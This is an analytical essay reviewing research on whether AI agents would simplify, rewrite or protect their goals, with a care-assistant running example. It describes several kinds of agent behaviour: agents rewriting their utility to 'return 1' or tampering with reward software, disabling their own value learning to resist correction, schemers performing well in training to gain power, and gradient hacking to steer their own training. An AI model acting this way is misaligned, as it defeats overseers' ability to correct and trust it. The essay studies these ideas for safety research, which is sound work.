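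Theorem 14 shows that the hedonistic agent's choice is optimal in every environment. No utility function in the model can give more than 1 per step, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example. The constant function reaches this maximum whatever the agent does, so a hedonistic agent has no better option than to adopt it immediately. Foresight doesn't change this, because no later choice can lower a score that is always 1.

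Everitt and colleagues worry about what the agent would do next. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep receiving its score, and people might find it hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off. Everitt and colleagues don't work out which conditions lead to which result.

"Return 1" is about as simple as a goal can be. It is short, takes almost no computation and cannot fail, but only the last of these attracts a hedonistic agent. Everitt and colleagues observe that for any policy, however complicated, some utility function gives 1 when the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 when it doesn't. A hedonistic agent could adopt that function, follow the policy and score 1 forever. The function might take millions of lines to write down, and the agent would still have no reason to prefer "return 1". The agent therefore has an incentive to choose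 a goal that is easier to achieve, but it will end up with a shorter one only if something else breaks the tie.

A riggable learner has a milder form of the same weakness, because it can only end up with goals that its learning process might produce, whereas the hedonistic agent can give itself any goal.

### Indifference and harmless changes

The ignorant agent has no incentive to simplify its goal, but it has no reason to protect it either. It gives the same value to two plans that differ only in a single rewrite (Theorem 15). Designers could easily build such an agent by accident if they gave it a model of the world in which its actions affect only things outside itself. Everitt and colleagues fear that it might damage itself without noticing. If a simpler goal freed even a little useful memory, the agent would prefer the rewrite, because it would value the extra memory and ignore the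 harm of changing its goal.

The realistic agent is the one Omohundro had in mind. Theorem 16 assumes that the agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, and shows that every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by that function. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so it expects the new policy to do worse than its current one and rejects it. Any policy it adopts is therefore as good as the first by the original utility function, and the same reasoning applies to every later change.

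Hibbard (2012) had already proved a version of this in *Model-based Utility Functions*. By his Proposition 4, an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement never changes itself. A strictly better policy would have to make a better choice at some later point, but the agent's own policy already makes the best choice at every point. Hibbard defends the condition by asking why an agent would bother to change itself for no improvement. But as Everitt and colleagues point out, even an ignorant agent will leave itself alone if it breaks every tie in favour of staying the same. Theorem 16 is stronger because it holds however the agent breaks ties.

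The theorem guarantees that the agent will act well in the situations it actually gets into, but not that it will keep its original goal, so it still allows some simplification. Suppose that only the care assistant could move its patient into a care home, and it has decided never to. It could then delete everything it has learned about how she would want to live in one, because none of its plans would put her there. If her family could also move her, the assistant might one day find her in a care home, so it would have to keep the information. In this model, the realistic agent neither gains from a harmless deletion nor avoids one. If a real assistant wrongly assumed that her family would never step in, it could delete information it would later need to care for her.

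The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic chess program might still tamper with the software that reports the results, so that it receives the reward for winning without having won. Such tampering makes the goal easier to satisfy without changing it. Omohundro proposes defining the goal by what should happen in the world rather than by a number in a register that counts wins.

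### An incentive to stop learning

An agent that wants to preserve its goal has a reason not to simplify it. But if the agent is still learning what to value, it may preserve the goal before it is complete. Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems with realistic agents, crediting the point to Nate Soares. If a realistic agent's utility function changes as it learns, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

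*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses Hibbard's 2001 proposal for a system that would learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then produce as much of it as possible. Soares objects that the system could trigger its recogniser most efficiently by building huge numbers of small animatronic figures that look happy. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.) The learned goal counts anything that looks happy, regardless of its size or moral worth. Nobody thinks to mention either, because in ordinary life nearly everything that looks happy in a human way is a human being.

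More training data could correct the goal. But the system might predict that more data would lower its rating of the figures and lead it to build fewer of them. If it could remove the part of itself that learns from the data, doing so would be a good idea by its current ratings. As Soares puts it, the system "would not automatically consider its own value learning framework a good thing".

The system isn't trying to simplify its goal. It wants more animatronic figures, and it would resist a correction that simplified this goal just as it resists one that complicates it. But early goals are likely to be crude. Soares warns that if the training examples show happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, the simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things that proclaim their happiness are valuable. An agent that stops learning at this point keeps that crude goal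 permanently.

Soares doubts that designers could solve the problem by locking the learning code, because they could hardly trust the lock once the system was powerful enough to model and modify itself. Omohundro suggests that even an agent with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code might build another agent to do what it cannot. Soares would prefer a system that gives a low rating to removing its own learning framework, but he knew of no complete proposal for building one.

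### What is an answer worth?

Whether an agent has an incentive to keep learning depends on how it treats its uncertainty about its goal. Suppose goals A and B are equally likely to be right, and the agent must choose between two acts. Act a is worth 10 if A is right and 0 if B is right. Act b is worth 0 if A is right and 4 if B is right. Before choosing, the agent can ask its principal, who will truthfully say which goal is right, and the agent will then pursue that goal.

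In one design, the agent's present goal is the average of the two goals, and it judges every choice by that average. Act a is worth 5 on average and act b is worth 2, so without an answer the agent does a and expects 5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up pursuing A and doing a, or pursuing B and doing b. By its present goal, asking therefore has an expected value of 3.5. The agent refuses to ask, and it would give up as much as 1.5 in value to avoid hearing the answer.

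An agent with another design treats the right goal as a fact it doesn't yet know. Without an answer, it also does a and expects 5. If it asks, it will do a when A is right and get 10, and do b when B is right and get 4. The average is 7, which is 2 more than it expects without an answer, so it would give up as much as 2 to ask.

These two agents would do the same things after hearing the answer. They differ only in how they score the results in advance. The first agent gives act a 5 points whichever goal turns out to be right. The second gives it 10 points if A is right and none if B is right, so the agent gets credit for matching its act to the goal.

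The same holds for any number of acts and goals. Write G(x) for the value of act x under goal G. For the agent that treats the right goal as an unknown fact,

value without the answer = max over x of Σ P(G) × G(x),

value with the answer = Σ P(G) × [ max over x of G(x) ].

The value with the answer cannot be lower, because the agent could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done without it. This is an instance of a general rule Bostrom cites, that the value of information is never negative in formal models.

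The other agent cannot ignore the answer, because the answer replaces the goal it acts on. Let M(x) be the average value of act x. Without the answer, the agent chooses an act with the largest M(x). With the answer, it chooses the act that is best under its new goal, and that act's M(x) can be no higher. The answer therefore never raises the average value the agent gets, and lowers it unless the new goal always leads to an act that also has the largest M(x). If the agent could hear the answer and keep its averaged goal, the answer would be worth exactly 0, because the agent would do a either way.

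The naive agent in Armstrong's Cake or Death problem was of this kind. His first repair, scoring each future by the goal the agent will have by then, gives the right result in this example. But the hedonistic agent uses the same rule, and it goes wrong if the agent can choose what it hears, for example by forging the answer so that the answer is always "A".

| How the agent scores the future | No answer | Honest answer | Forged answer "A" |
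|---|---|---|---|
| By today's average of the two goals | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| By the goal it will have then | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| By the right goal, which it doesn't yet know | 5 | 7 | 5 |

In that case, the agent that uses its future goal prefers the forgery, much as the child prefers to ask its mother. The agent that treats the right goal as a fact values a forged answer no more than no answer.

The last design can preserve its goal and still learn. Its goal is to do what is right by whichever of A and B is correct, and this stays the same while its beliefs about A and B change. If it is a realistic agent, it will protect this goal, which gives it a reason to go on learning. Hibbard makes a similar distinction between beliefs and goals. He notes that an agent cannot judge a more accurate model of the world using predictions from its current one, and must learn it from past observations. An agent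 that treats the right goal as a fact also learns what its principal wants from past observations. Similarly, Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their values change, and suggests this may be because they don't know precisely what their values are.

Such an agent also has a reason not to simplify. If it deleted goal B, it would do *a* regardless of what its principal said, and would expect 5 instead of 7. This loss of 2 is exactly the value of the principal's answer.

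Several things can lower the value of an answer. Bostrom notes that the general rule assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake and that others cannot see what it knows. Answers can also be unreliable. In the example, an answer that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth only 0.6, and one that is right less than about 71 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because the agent would take action a regardless of the answer. Asking usually takes time, too.

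An answer is also worth less as the agent becomes more confident. If goal A already has a probability of 0.99, even a perfectly reliable answer is worth only 0.04. A care assistant that has to interrupt its patient to ask will therefore stop asking at some point, and it may never look further into a value it considers unlikely. This gives it a reason to stop asking but not to delete the value, which keeps its small weight in case asking becomes less disruptive. However, the assistant would also expect to lose at most 0.04 by deleting the value, so a very small saving could outweigh the loss.

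### How closely do today's systems fit?

Among these designs, only the hedonistic agent benefits just from having an easier goal. Everitt and colleagues associate this design with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more reward. They argue that an agent built to maximise its score at each moment has an incentive to modify itself. This is plausible for some systems, depending on what the agent can access.

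Q-learning, the algorithm from the gridworld experiments, learns by trial and error. If one action overwrote the code that calculates the reward, and the agent happened to try it during training, the algorithm would record high rewards from then on and come to favour that action. The agent would then behave like a hedonistic one without comparing two goals. But if the agent can't change the reward code, or never tries the action, nothing in the algorithm makes it look for "return 1".

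The language models behind current AI assistants fit the definitions less closely. During training, a separate program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, partly in response to rewards calculated outside it. Developers then usually keep those numbers fixed while people use the model. No line of code in the model holds its utility function, so there is nothing to replace with "return 1". If the model has goals, they came from training and need not include reward. A model that planned without considering that further training might change its goals would resemble the ignorant agent. If it did consider this, and judged the change by its present goals, it would resemble the realistic agent and could have a reason to avoid being trained.

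In practice, the closest thing to an agent rewriting its goal may be an assistant editing its notes on what its user wants. Suppose the care assistant has to shorten its notes. If it scored itself by the edited notes, it would gain by cutting the wishes that are hardest to satisfy. If it treated the current notes as its goal, it would cut only what would never affect a decision, but it would also have a reason to stop adding to them. If it treated the notes as evidence of what the patient wants, it would try to keep them accurate. The theorems cannot predict which of these a trained model would do, because they assume an explicit rule for evaluating plans, and nobody writes such a rule into a language model by hand.

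## Does the cost of computation give an agent reason to simplify?

The theorems about rewriting goals assume that an agent can store its goal and find its best plan without using any resources. Real agents need time, electricity and hardware to plan. Omohundro expects an agent to divide its resources among its parts so that a little more would add the same expected utility in any of them, and he applies this to computation and memory as well as to sense organs. An agent following that rule would devote few resources to a part of its goal that takes a lot of computation to evaluate and rarely affects a decision.

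An agent gains by planning with a simpler stand-in for its goal when

computation saved > value lost,

provided that it measures both by the original goal. Computation has a value on that scale because the agent could have spent the same time and energy on something else that the goal favours. The value lost is the difference between what the full plan and the simple plan would achieve by the original goal. The stand-in's own score doesn't count.

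This condition favours cheaper goals, which need not be shorter or easier.

### A worked example

Suppose the care assistant plans its patient's week, and one of the things she values is privacy. She lives alone, so privacy hardly ever affects the plan, but it would matter a great deal if a relative came to stay. Planning with all her values produces a week worth 100 and costs 15 to compute. Planning without privacy costs only 6 and produces a week worth 96, or 60 if there is a relative in the house. (The numbers are again invented.)

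The assistant could also keep privacy in its goal, plan without it in ordinary weeks, and spend 1 each week checking whether anyone is staying. If someone is, it would plan using all her values.

| Way of planning | Net value if she is alone | Net value if a relative is staying |
|---|---|---|
| Use every value | 85 | 85 |
| Delete privacy | 90 | 54 |
| Keep privacy and check for visitors | 89 | 84 |

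If the probability of a visitor is p, deletion is worth 90 − 36p on average and checking is worth 89 − 5p. Deletion beats full planning when p is below 5/36, or about 14 per cent, but it is the best of the three only when p is below about 3 per cent. Checking is best between about 3 and 80 per cent, and full planning is best above 80 per cent.

To see what this depends on, let s be the computation that the assistant saves by leaving privacy out, k the cost of checking, L₀ the value lost when she is alone and L₁ the value lost when she has a visitor. Here s = 9, k = 1, L₀ = 4 and L₁ = 40. Then

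checking beats full planning if (1 − p)(s − L₀) > k,

checking beats deletion if p(L₁ − s) > k.

If checking costs nothing, the assistant never gains by deleting a value that is worth the extra planning when it matters. But the check has to have a low cost and be fairly reliable. A check that cost more than about 4.3 would never be the best option. One that still cost 1 but missed one visitor in five would be the best option only for probabilities between about 4 and 36 per cent.

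Deletion also looks better over a week than over a year. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each week that a relative will move in permanently. In the first week, deletion is worth about 89.3 and checking about 88.9. Over a year, the relative would be there for an average of about 39 per cent of the weeks, so deletion would average about 76 a week and checking about 87.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has remarked that an agent can spread the cost of planning over many acts, so the saving may be small. If the assistant could use each plan for ten weeks, full planning would cost 1.5 a week and planning that ignores privacy would cost 0.6. The saving of 0.9 would no longer exceed the loss of 4, even when nobody is staying.

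### Why delete anything?

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) ask why an agent would change its utility function in order to do better by its current one. If behaving as it would after the change serves its current goal, the agent could simply behave that way and keep the goal. They answer that sometimes the change itself brings the benefit. For example, a villain with a brain scanner might threaten to destroy everything the agent values unless its utility function changes.

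If ignoring privacy makes planning faster, the care assistant can ignore it while planning and still keep the value in memory. Saving planning time therefore gives it a reason for a working simplification, but no further reason for goal replacement. Deleting the value benefits the assistant only if keeping it uses resources, such as storage space or time for the weekly check.

Omohundro allows an exception for storage. In his 2008 talk, he says that an agent whose utility function takes up significant storage may gain by deleting portions it doesn't expect to use, though he thinks this is "probably not so likely". Utility functions usually need only a small part of a system's resources. He also warns that deletion is very risky, because a change in outside circumstances can make a seemingly improbable event much more likely.

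He is probably right about storage. A thousand pages of plain text about a patient would take up about as much space as one phone photo. Reading those pages before every decision could take a lot of computation, but the assistant could use another working simplification, keeping most of the pages in a file and opening it when something unusual happened.

Under severe competition, even small savings in computation might matter. Miller and colleagues imagine many AI systems that are barely surviving, each giving up a little of its original goal for a slight advantage, until they all have nearly the same goal. In their story, the advantage comes from influencing other systems, which can partly observe the goal, and not from saving memory. But an agent that would otherwise be destroyed might also delete part of its goal to save a little memory.

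### People plan with simplified models

There is good evidence that people use working simplifications to save effort. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, consider someone moving furniture around a living room. She might think about what happens when she pulls the coffee table but ignore the couch behind her. This makes her plan easier to work out, but she backs into the couch when she carries it out.

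They call a simplified model of a task a construal, and define its value as

utility of using its plan in the real task − cost of thinking with it.

The cost is the number of cause-and-effect relationships in the model. Including the couch adds one to the cost, so she should include it if stumbling would reduce her utility by more than that. The simplified model leaves out facts about how the world works, but it has the same utility function as the real task, so it keeps everything the person wants.

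To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and they tended to give higher ratings to obstacles that the theory predicted they would include in their plans. The researchers then designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for finding it. In one version of this experiment, 78 people were asked which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just finished. The theory predicted how accurate and how confident they were. It also contributed more to explaining their answers than any of ten alternative predictors, including ones based on standard search methods and on visual cues.

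These experiments measure memory, which is only indirect evidence of what people considered while planning. They also concern obstacles rather than values. All the participants had the same goal, reaching a marked square, and none could save effort by giving up part of it.

Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good simplification, which is a problem for an agent that wants to save computation. The care assistant's comparison relied on knowing that leaving out privacy loses 4 in an ordinary week and 40 in an unusual one. Working out these numbers exactly would require the full planning that the assistant is trying to avoid. It could estimate them from earlier weeks, but if it has never seen a relative come to stay, it has no experience on which to base the 40.

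### Are simple plans more likely to be good ones?

It seems sensible for an agent to keep its rules simple even if it has unlimited computation. People usually justify simple beliefs by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence, so a similar principle might justify simple plans.

One argument for Occam's razor is that the probabilities of all rival hypotheses must add up to one. There are far more long hypotheses than short ones, so most of the long ones must have very low probability. Expected utilities don't have to add up to a fixed total, so an agent that discovers one plan is better than it thought has no need to lower its estimate of the others. If it knows what every plan would achieve and can compare them without using any time or computation, it should choose the best, whether that plan is a simple rule or a table with a million entries.

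Simple beliefs lead to plans with short descriptions. If a short hypothesis describes the world, adding "the best plan for that world" to it describes the best plan in only a few more words. But an agent can have this description without being able to work out the plan. For example, the rules of chess fit on a few pages, but nobody has computed perfect play from them.

An agent has a better reason to prefer simple plans when it has to estimate how good each plan is. If it chooses the plan with the highest estimate, it will tend to choose one it has overrated. Suppose it compares a simple plan that it knows is worth 95 with a thousand elaborate plans that are each worth 90, and its estimates of the elaborate ones are off by up to 10 in either direction. At least one of them will almost certainly look better than the simple plan, so the agent will choose it and get 90 instead of 95. It would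 have done better to distrust elaborate plans, much as statisticians distrust elaborate models fitted to noisy data.

The case for simplicity here comes from errors in prediction, and machine learning practice partly fits this explanation. Designers often penalise complexity in the parts of a system that make predictions. However, several popular reinforcement learning algorithms give their policies a bonus for varied behaviour, which need not make the policies simpler.

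Simple rules can also help an agent deal with others. They are easier to check and leave fewer ambiguities to exploit, so others may trust the agent's promises more readily.

But these are all reasons to have simple plans, and a simple plan can serve a complicated goal. "Take her for a walk with a friend every afternoon" might serve a patient's health, independence and need for company. The assistant needs the full goal to recognize that this plan is good and to notice when it no longer is.

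An agent can also reduce the computation that planning takes by pursuing one narrow goal at a time. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes agents that repeatedly choose a state of the world to aim for and get a reward of 1 for being in it. After choosing a goal, such an agent can plan over a much smaller set of possibilities, though it may stick with a bad choice for too long. It chooses each new goal by a higher-order standard that stays in place, so in this respect the goals resemble working simplifications.

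If an agent chose goals by expected reward, Gershman notes, it would keep choosing the nearest goal it could achieve. He proposes that it instead seek rewards that are better than it expected. Once it has mastered a goal, it expects the full reward, so it has a reason to try something else. Declaring every state rewarding wouldn't help it for long, because it would come to expect those rewards. But Gershman is asking how an agent could keep finding new goals that are neither too easy nor too hard. His agents haven't learned any human values that they could drop, so his proposal has little bearing on whether a value learner would delete one to save computation.

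### How much can a missing value cost?

The loss of 40 in the example is for an assistant that merely overlooks privacy. The assistant could do much more damage if it gave up privacy for small gains elsewhere, for example by filming every room to prevent falls.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how large such losses can become. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's goal includes only some of them. The person always wants more of every attribute, but resources are too limited to keep increasing them all. The robot's score rises with each attribute in its goal, and the robot keeps changing the world until its score is as close as it can get to the maximum.

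By Theorem 1, if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal is at its lowest possible level. The robot gives these attributes no weight, so if one were any higher, it could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in its goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none of them can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with 5 of each. The designers leave well-being and diversity out of the system's objective because well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality gets about 7.1 of each and none of the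 other two, for a total of about 14.1.

In the simulation, the total rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two attributes the designers choose. A short trial of such a system could therefore look like a success.

Under Theorem 2, the loss can grow without limit if, roughly, no gain in some attributes, however large, can make up for an unlimited loss in others. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be closed and bounded.) Pursuing any fixed goal that omits an attribute will then eventually reduce utility below any given level, if the missing attribute can fall far enough.

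Suppose the care assistant divides ten hours a week between exercise and company. If the patient cared only about the total number of hours, leaving out company would do no harm, because she would get an hour of exercise for every hour of company she lost. But suppose instead that one hour of either is worth zero points, and that each doubling of the time adds a point and each halving subtracts one. With five hours of each, she has about 4.6 points. If the assistant cares only about exercise but must provide at least an hour of company, she has 3.2. With a minimum of one minute she has −2.6, and with a minimum of one second, −8.5. Her loss grows without limit as the time for company approaches zero.

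The model assumes that the attributes compete for resources, and that the robot's goal never changes and it never has enough of anything. A robot that settled for a good plan instead of searching for the best one would do less damage, and some values might survive because neglecting them frees no resources the robot can use. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe (2026)* places the result among arguments for limiting how hard a system optimises.

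Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better if the robot's goal can refer to the whole state of the world, or if she can update the goal as the world changes. They prove that regular updates can benefit her even under adversarial assumptions about the robot. An agent that simplified its goal but kept the original could do some of this updating itself, by checking from time to time what the simplified goal had neglected, but if it had deleted the original, it would depend on her to notice what was missing.

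An agent that foresees all this has a reason not to delete the value, because the size of the loss adds to the right-hand side of the condition.

### When a shortcut becomes the goal

An agent can also save computation by rewarding itself for useful steps instead of planning all the way to their outcomes. Similarly, Marklund and colleagues note that designers often reward means as well as ends because a system can learn useful behaviour faster from frequent rewards than from rare ones. In their three-state example, the agent must pass through an unpleasant state (reward −1) to reach a large prize, and even a small error can ruin the result.

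Suppose the agent first waits an average of 98 steps in the neutral state, and the prize is worth 100. A full round then takes 100 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.99 a step. Suppose also that the agent's reward function gives the unpleasant state a reward of x instead of −1. By that function, staying there forever earns x a step, while going round earns (x + 100)/100, so staying looks better if x exceeds about 1.01. An error of just over 2 points, small next to a prize of 100, therefore makes the agent stay in the unpleasant state and earn −1 a step instead of 0.99.

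The example also shows how an agent can use a shortcut safely. Marklund and colleagues distinguish the reward of a state from its value, which also includes the rewards the agent can expect afterwards, compared with its long-run average. If we set the value of the neutral state at 0, the unpleasant state has a value of about 97 and the prize about 99. An agent that uses these values to choose its next step behaves perfectly while looking only one step ahead. It leaves the unpleasant state and takes the prize because 99 is more than 97.

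But if the agent treats the same numbers as rewards to collect, it does the worst thing possible and stays in the unpleasant state, because it can collect 97 a step there and only about 2 a step by going round. The stored values are a working simplification as long as the agent uses them to estimate what its original goal will bring, but they replace that goal if the agent starts to pursue them for their own sake.

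A value learner can make this mistake without choosing to. Marklund and colleagues study people who compare single steps from the same state and consider where each step leads in the long run. A common learning method assumes that people judge only the immediate reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that connect all the states, the method learns a reward function equal to each state's value plus a constant (Theorem 2). In the three-state example with a 98-step wait, this produces the worst possible behaviour for any prize above about 1.01 (Theorem 3).

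This is a fault in how the agent learns, so it shows how much harm a simplified goal can do, not whether the agent would have reason to adopt one. Theorems 1 and 3 also cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever high rewards are rare and the agent can linger in unrewarding states that lead to them. They acknowledge that real reward functions probably won't mix reward and value as neatly as their definition requires.

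### Values the agent never learned

Comparing costs and benefits protects a value only if the agent has learned it. Suppose the care assistant has only seen its patient living alone and has not learned that she cares about privacy. It rates a plan for the week that ignores privacy at 100, whether or not a relative is staying. It therefore detects no loss, has nothing to check for, and wouldn't classify the plan as a simplification.

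A value the assistant has partly learned may not be much safer. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance she cares about privacy. Even if a relative is certain to move in, it expects to lose only 0.1 × 40 = 4 by leaving privacy out, and it saves 9. It therefore drops the value no matter how likely a visitor is. But if she does care about privacy, she could lose the full 40.

The assistant could ask her first. If a relative is certain to move in, a reliable answer would let it save 9 in the nine cases out of ten where she doesn't care, and plan fully in the tenth. The average gain would be 8.1, compared with 5 if it doesn't ask, so it would give up to 3.1 for the answer. But it can only ask about values it has thought of.

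People's mental shortcuts can hide their values from an agent that learns by watching them. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning (2025)* applies the theory of simplified planning in reverse to infer what people paid attention to from how they behaved. A driver who thinks only about the car she is overtaking may plan a manoeuvre that could hit another car in the passing lane. A value learner that assumed she had considered every car might conclude that she didn't mind the risk. A patient who lives alone and leaves her bedroom door open may never have had a reason to think about privacy, but her assistant could easily take the open door as evidence that she doesn't want any.

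## Do training and reflection favour simpler goals even if the agent has no incentive?

An assistant might see its patient's open bedroom door and settle on a simple explanation, that the patient doesn't want privacy. It gains nothing from this mistake. If training often produces mistakes like this, someone who saw only the simplified goal could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent had an incentive to simplify it.

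### How training can shorten a goal

Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, in small steps that reduce its errors or raise its reward. Many different parameter settings usually fit the training data about equally well, and training tends to find the simpler ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. For example, if the data points lie along a line, the network will probably learn something close to that line, although many wavy curves also pass through the same points.

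Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives two reasons to expect training to favour simpler goals. First, a network has a limited number of parameters, so the fewer it uses to store its goal, the more it has left for doing the task well. Gradient descent may therefore favour a shorter goal because it leads to higher reward. Second, gradient descent may favour simple solutions even if they bring no extra reward. Carlsmith finds the first reason more convincing. For the second, he cites evidence that a network with random parameters is more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one, though he hasn't looked into it closely. Developers often strengthen this bias with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small.

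Neither reason gives the agent an incentive, because gradient descent doesn't select changes by whether they serve the agent's current goal. It can simplify a goal that the agent would have protected if it could.

The case for a simplicity bias is also weaker for goals than for beliefs. A network that favours simple solutions may make better predictions because the world contains simple patterns. As Carlsmith notes, this explanation doesn't apply to goals unless there is a true goal to discover. A value learner does have something to discover, namely what its principal values, but nobody has shown that this is simple.

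### How much would a shorter goal save?

Carlsmith asks whether a bias towards simpler goals would favour schemers, AI systems that perform well in training to gain power later. Many long-term goals could motivate a system to do this, so training could give a schemer whichever of them is simplest. A system that shares its developers' aims must have one particular goal, which may be complex.

He makes a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, so leaving it out of the goal saves no more than a millionth of the model's capacity.

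Even this estimate is too high, because a capable model needs a concept of honesty anyway to understand the people it deals with. The estimate should count only the extra parameters needed to make that concept part of the model's goal. If the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a thousand trillion), it could label each one with only 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the goal with the shortest label would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the total. Carlsmith offers this only as an intuition, and nobody knows whether networks store goals this way.

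On the same assumptions, a care assistant that valued only its patient's health, instead of her health, independence and company, would save about 100 parameters, plus the few needed to weigh the three against each other. That seems far too few to affect its reward. Carlsmith suggests the saving might matter more early in training, when the network is not yet using many of its parameters well.

Carlsmith expects a schemer's goal to have some connection with its training. Very strong selection for short goals could remove that connection. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the shortest long-term goal that a model could represent, such selection would tend to produce schemers with that goal, even if every training task had been about collecting gold coins.

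Strong selection for simpler goals would also give a system less reason to scheme. In the usual account, a schemer performs well so that training leaves its goal alone. But if training keeps shortening the goal however well the system performs, the original goal won't survive, and a system that knows this may not scheme at all.

Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a related objection. A schemer behaves well whichever long-term goal it has, so reward no longer keeps the goal fixed, and even a weak bias could change it. The same could happen to any value that never affects behaviour in training. If a care assistant trained only in homes where the patient lived alone, it might earn the same reward with or without a concern for privacy. Training might then remove that concern even if doing so freed only 50 parameters, because removing it would not reduce the reward.

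### Systematizing values

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes one way a goal might become simpler as an agent learns to think about it. Ngo defines value systematization as learning to represent earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this with science, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. A scientist weighs a theory's simplicity against how well it fits the data, while an agent systematizing its values weighs simplicity against preserving the values and goals it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism.

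His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. That principle explains many of the intuitions and resolves conflicts between them, but also commits utilitarians to some conclusions most people reject. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it was useful.

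An AI system that valued emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might systematize these values into the goal of gaining influence over people. One that valued obedience and human morality might instead adopt the goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, which Ngo considers a helpful result.

A systematized goal, such as maximising welfare, is shorter to state but not necessarily quicker or easier to apply. But Ngo argues that separate rules can also be slow to apply, because an agent may have no procedure for deciding what to do when two of them clash.

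Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. Suppose an AI system has learned to value acquiring resources and then trains in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money there earns as much reward as valuing resources, so if money is the simpler concept, the broader value may disappear.

Concretization can also remove a value that systematization has left out. Suppose a care assistant comes to treat exercise, diet, sleep and company as parts of its patient's wellbeing, but the patient also wants her late husband's chair to stay where it is. That wish doesn't fit under wellbeing, so once the rest of the goal has been simplified, the wish makes up a large share of what remains, and dropping it would simplify the goal considerably. Ngo points out that the same process could also do some good by removing a harmful goal that rarely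 affects what a system does.

Ngo doubts that any of this would end in an absurdly simple goal, such as Yudkowsky's example of an AI system that wants only to fill the universe with a certain kind of molecular squiggle. To reach such a goal, a system would have to give up nearly everything it valued earlier, so even a moderately conservative one would resist. He expects early advanced systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains are more limited in size and data and so need simplicity more.

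He also argues that squiggles may not be especially simple. A system that understands the world has concepts at many scales, and given those concepts, "human flourishing" may take hardly more description than "squiggles". Carlsmith's estimate of 50 parameters supports this. If all these goals are about equally short to describe, simplicity bias gives little reason to expect squiggles, though it barely favours human flourishing either.

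### Could an agent choose to systematize?

Ngo mostly treats systematization as something gradient descent does to a model, but he thinks a model could also take part. It might work out which new values would best unify its existing ones, intending training to build those values into its parameters. This would be gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately steers its own training.

A commenter on the post asked why a model would want to replace its values with a simpler one. If it values X, Y and Z, and W explains all three, the commenter argued, it can use W as a working simplification and keep the original values. Ngo replied that the original values may not be clear enough to keep. For example, someone with several moral rules may not know what to do when two of them conflict, or exactly what counts as lying, and a broader value can settle both questions.

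This explains why an agent would want to complete its goal, but not why it would want a shorter one. Suppose honesty and kindness conflict when a patient asks her assistant whether she is getting worse. The assistant could adopt a general theory of wellbeing that covers both values. It could instead add a clause saying that honesty comes first when she asks about her health, which would make the goal longer. Another commenter suggested resolving conflicts with such exceptions, and compared this with chess, where experts' rules fill up with them. Judged by the assistant's current goal, the theory is no better than the clause, and it is worse if it changes any answer the goal already gives.

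An agent that values simplicity itself does have an incentive to simplify its other values, because doing so is better by its current standard, as long as it doesn't lose too much of what else it cares about. A bias in training could create this incentive by teaching the agent to prefer simplicity. Ngo imagines a system that earns reward for accurately describing its intentions before each task, and so learns to favour intentions that it can describe and justify quickly.

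Ngo's suggestion and Carlsmith's point about goals that training keeps shortening together suggest that an agent could have an incentive to simplify its goal only because it expects a worse simplification otherwise. Suppose a care assistant expects further training to reduce its goal to "no recorded incidents", and by its current goal it rates the resulting care at 20 out of 100. It could instead steer training towards "her wellbeing", which it rates at 80. It would rather keep its full goal, but if it can't, it gains 60 points by choosing the simplification. To do so, it would need to predict and influence its own training in some detail.

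The best evidence that agents systematize their values comes from people, and it isn't obvious why people do it. The computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested some possible reasons why we simplify our morality. People who want to reason explicitly about their values have to put them into words, and can only consider a limited amount at once. Moral philosophers may gain status from theories that are simple and fit many intuitions. Simple values also make it easier to show a community that you share its views. Or people may have carried over a taste for simplicity from beliefs, where it works well, to values, where it may not.

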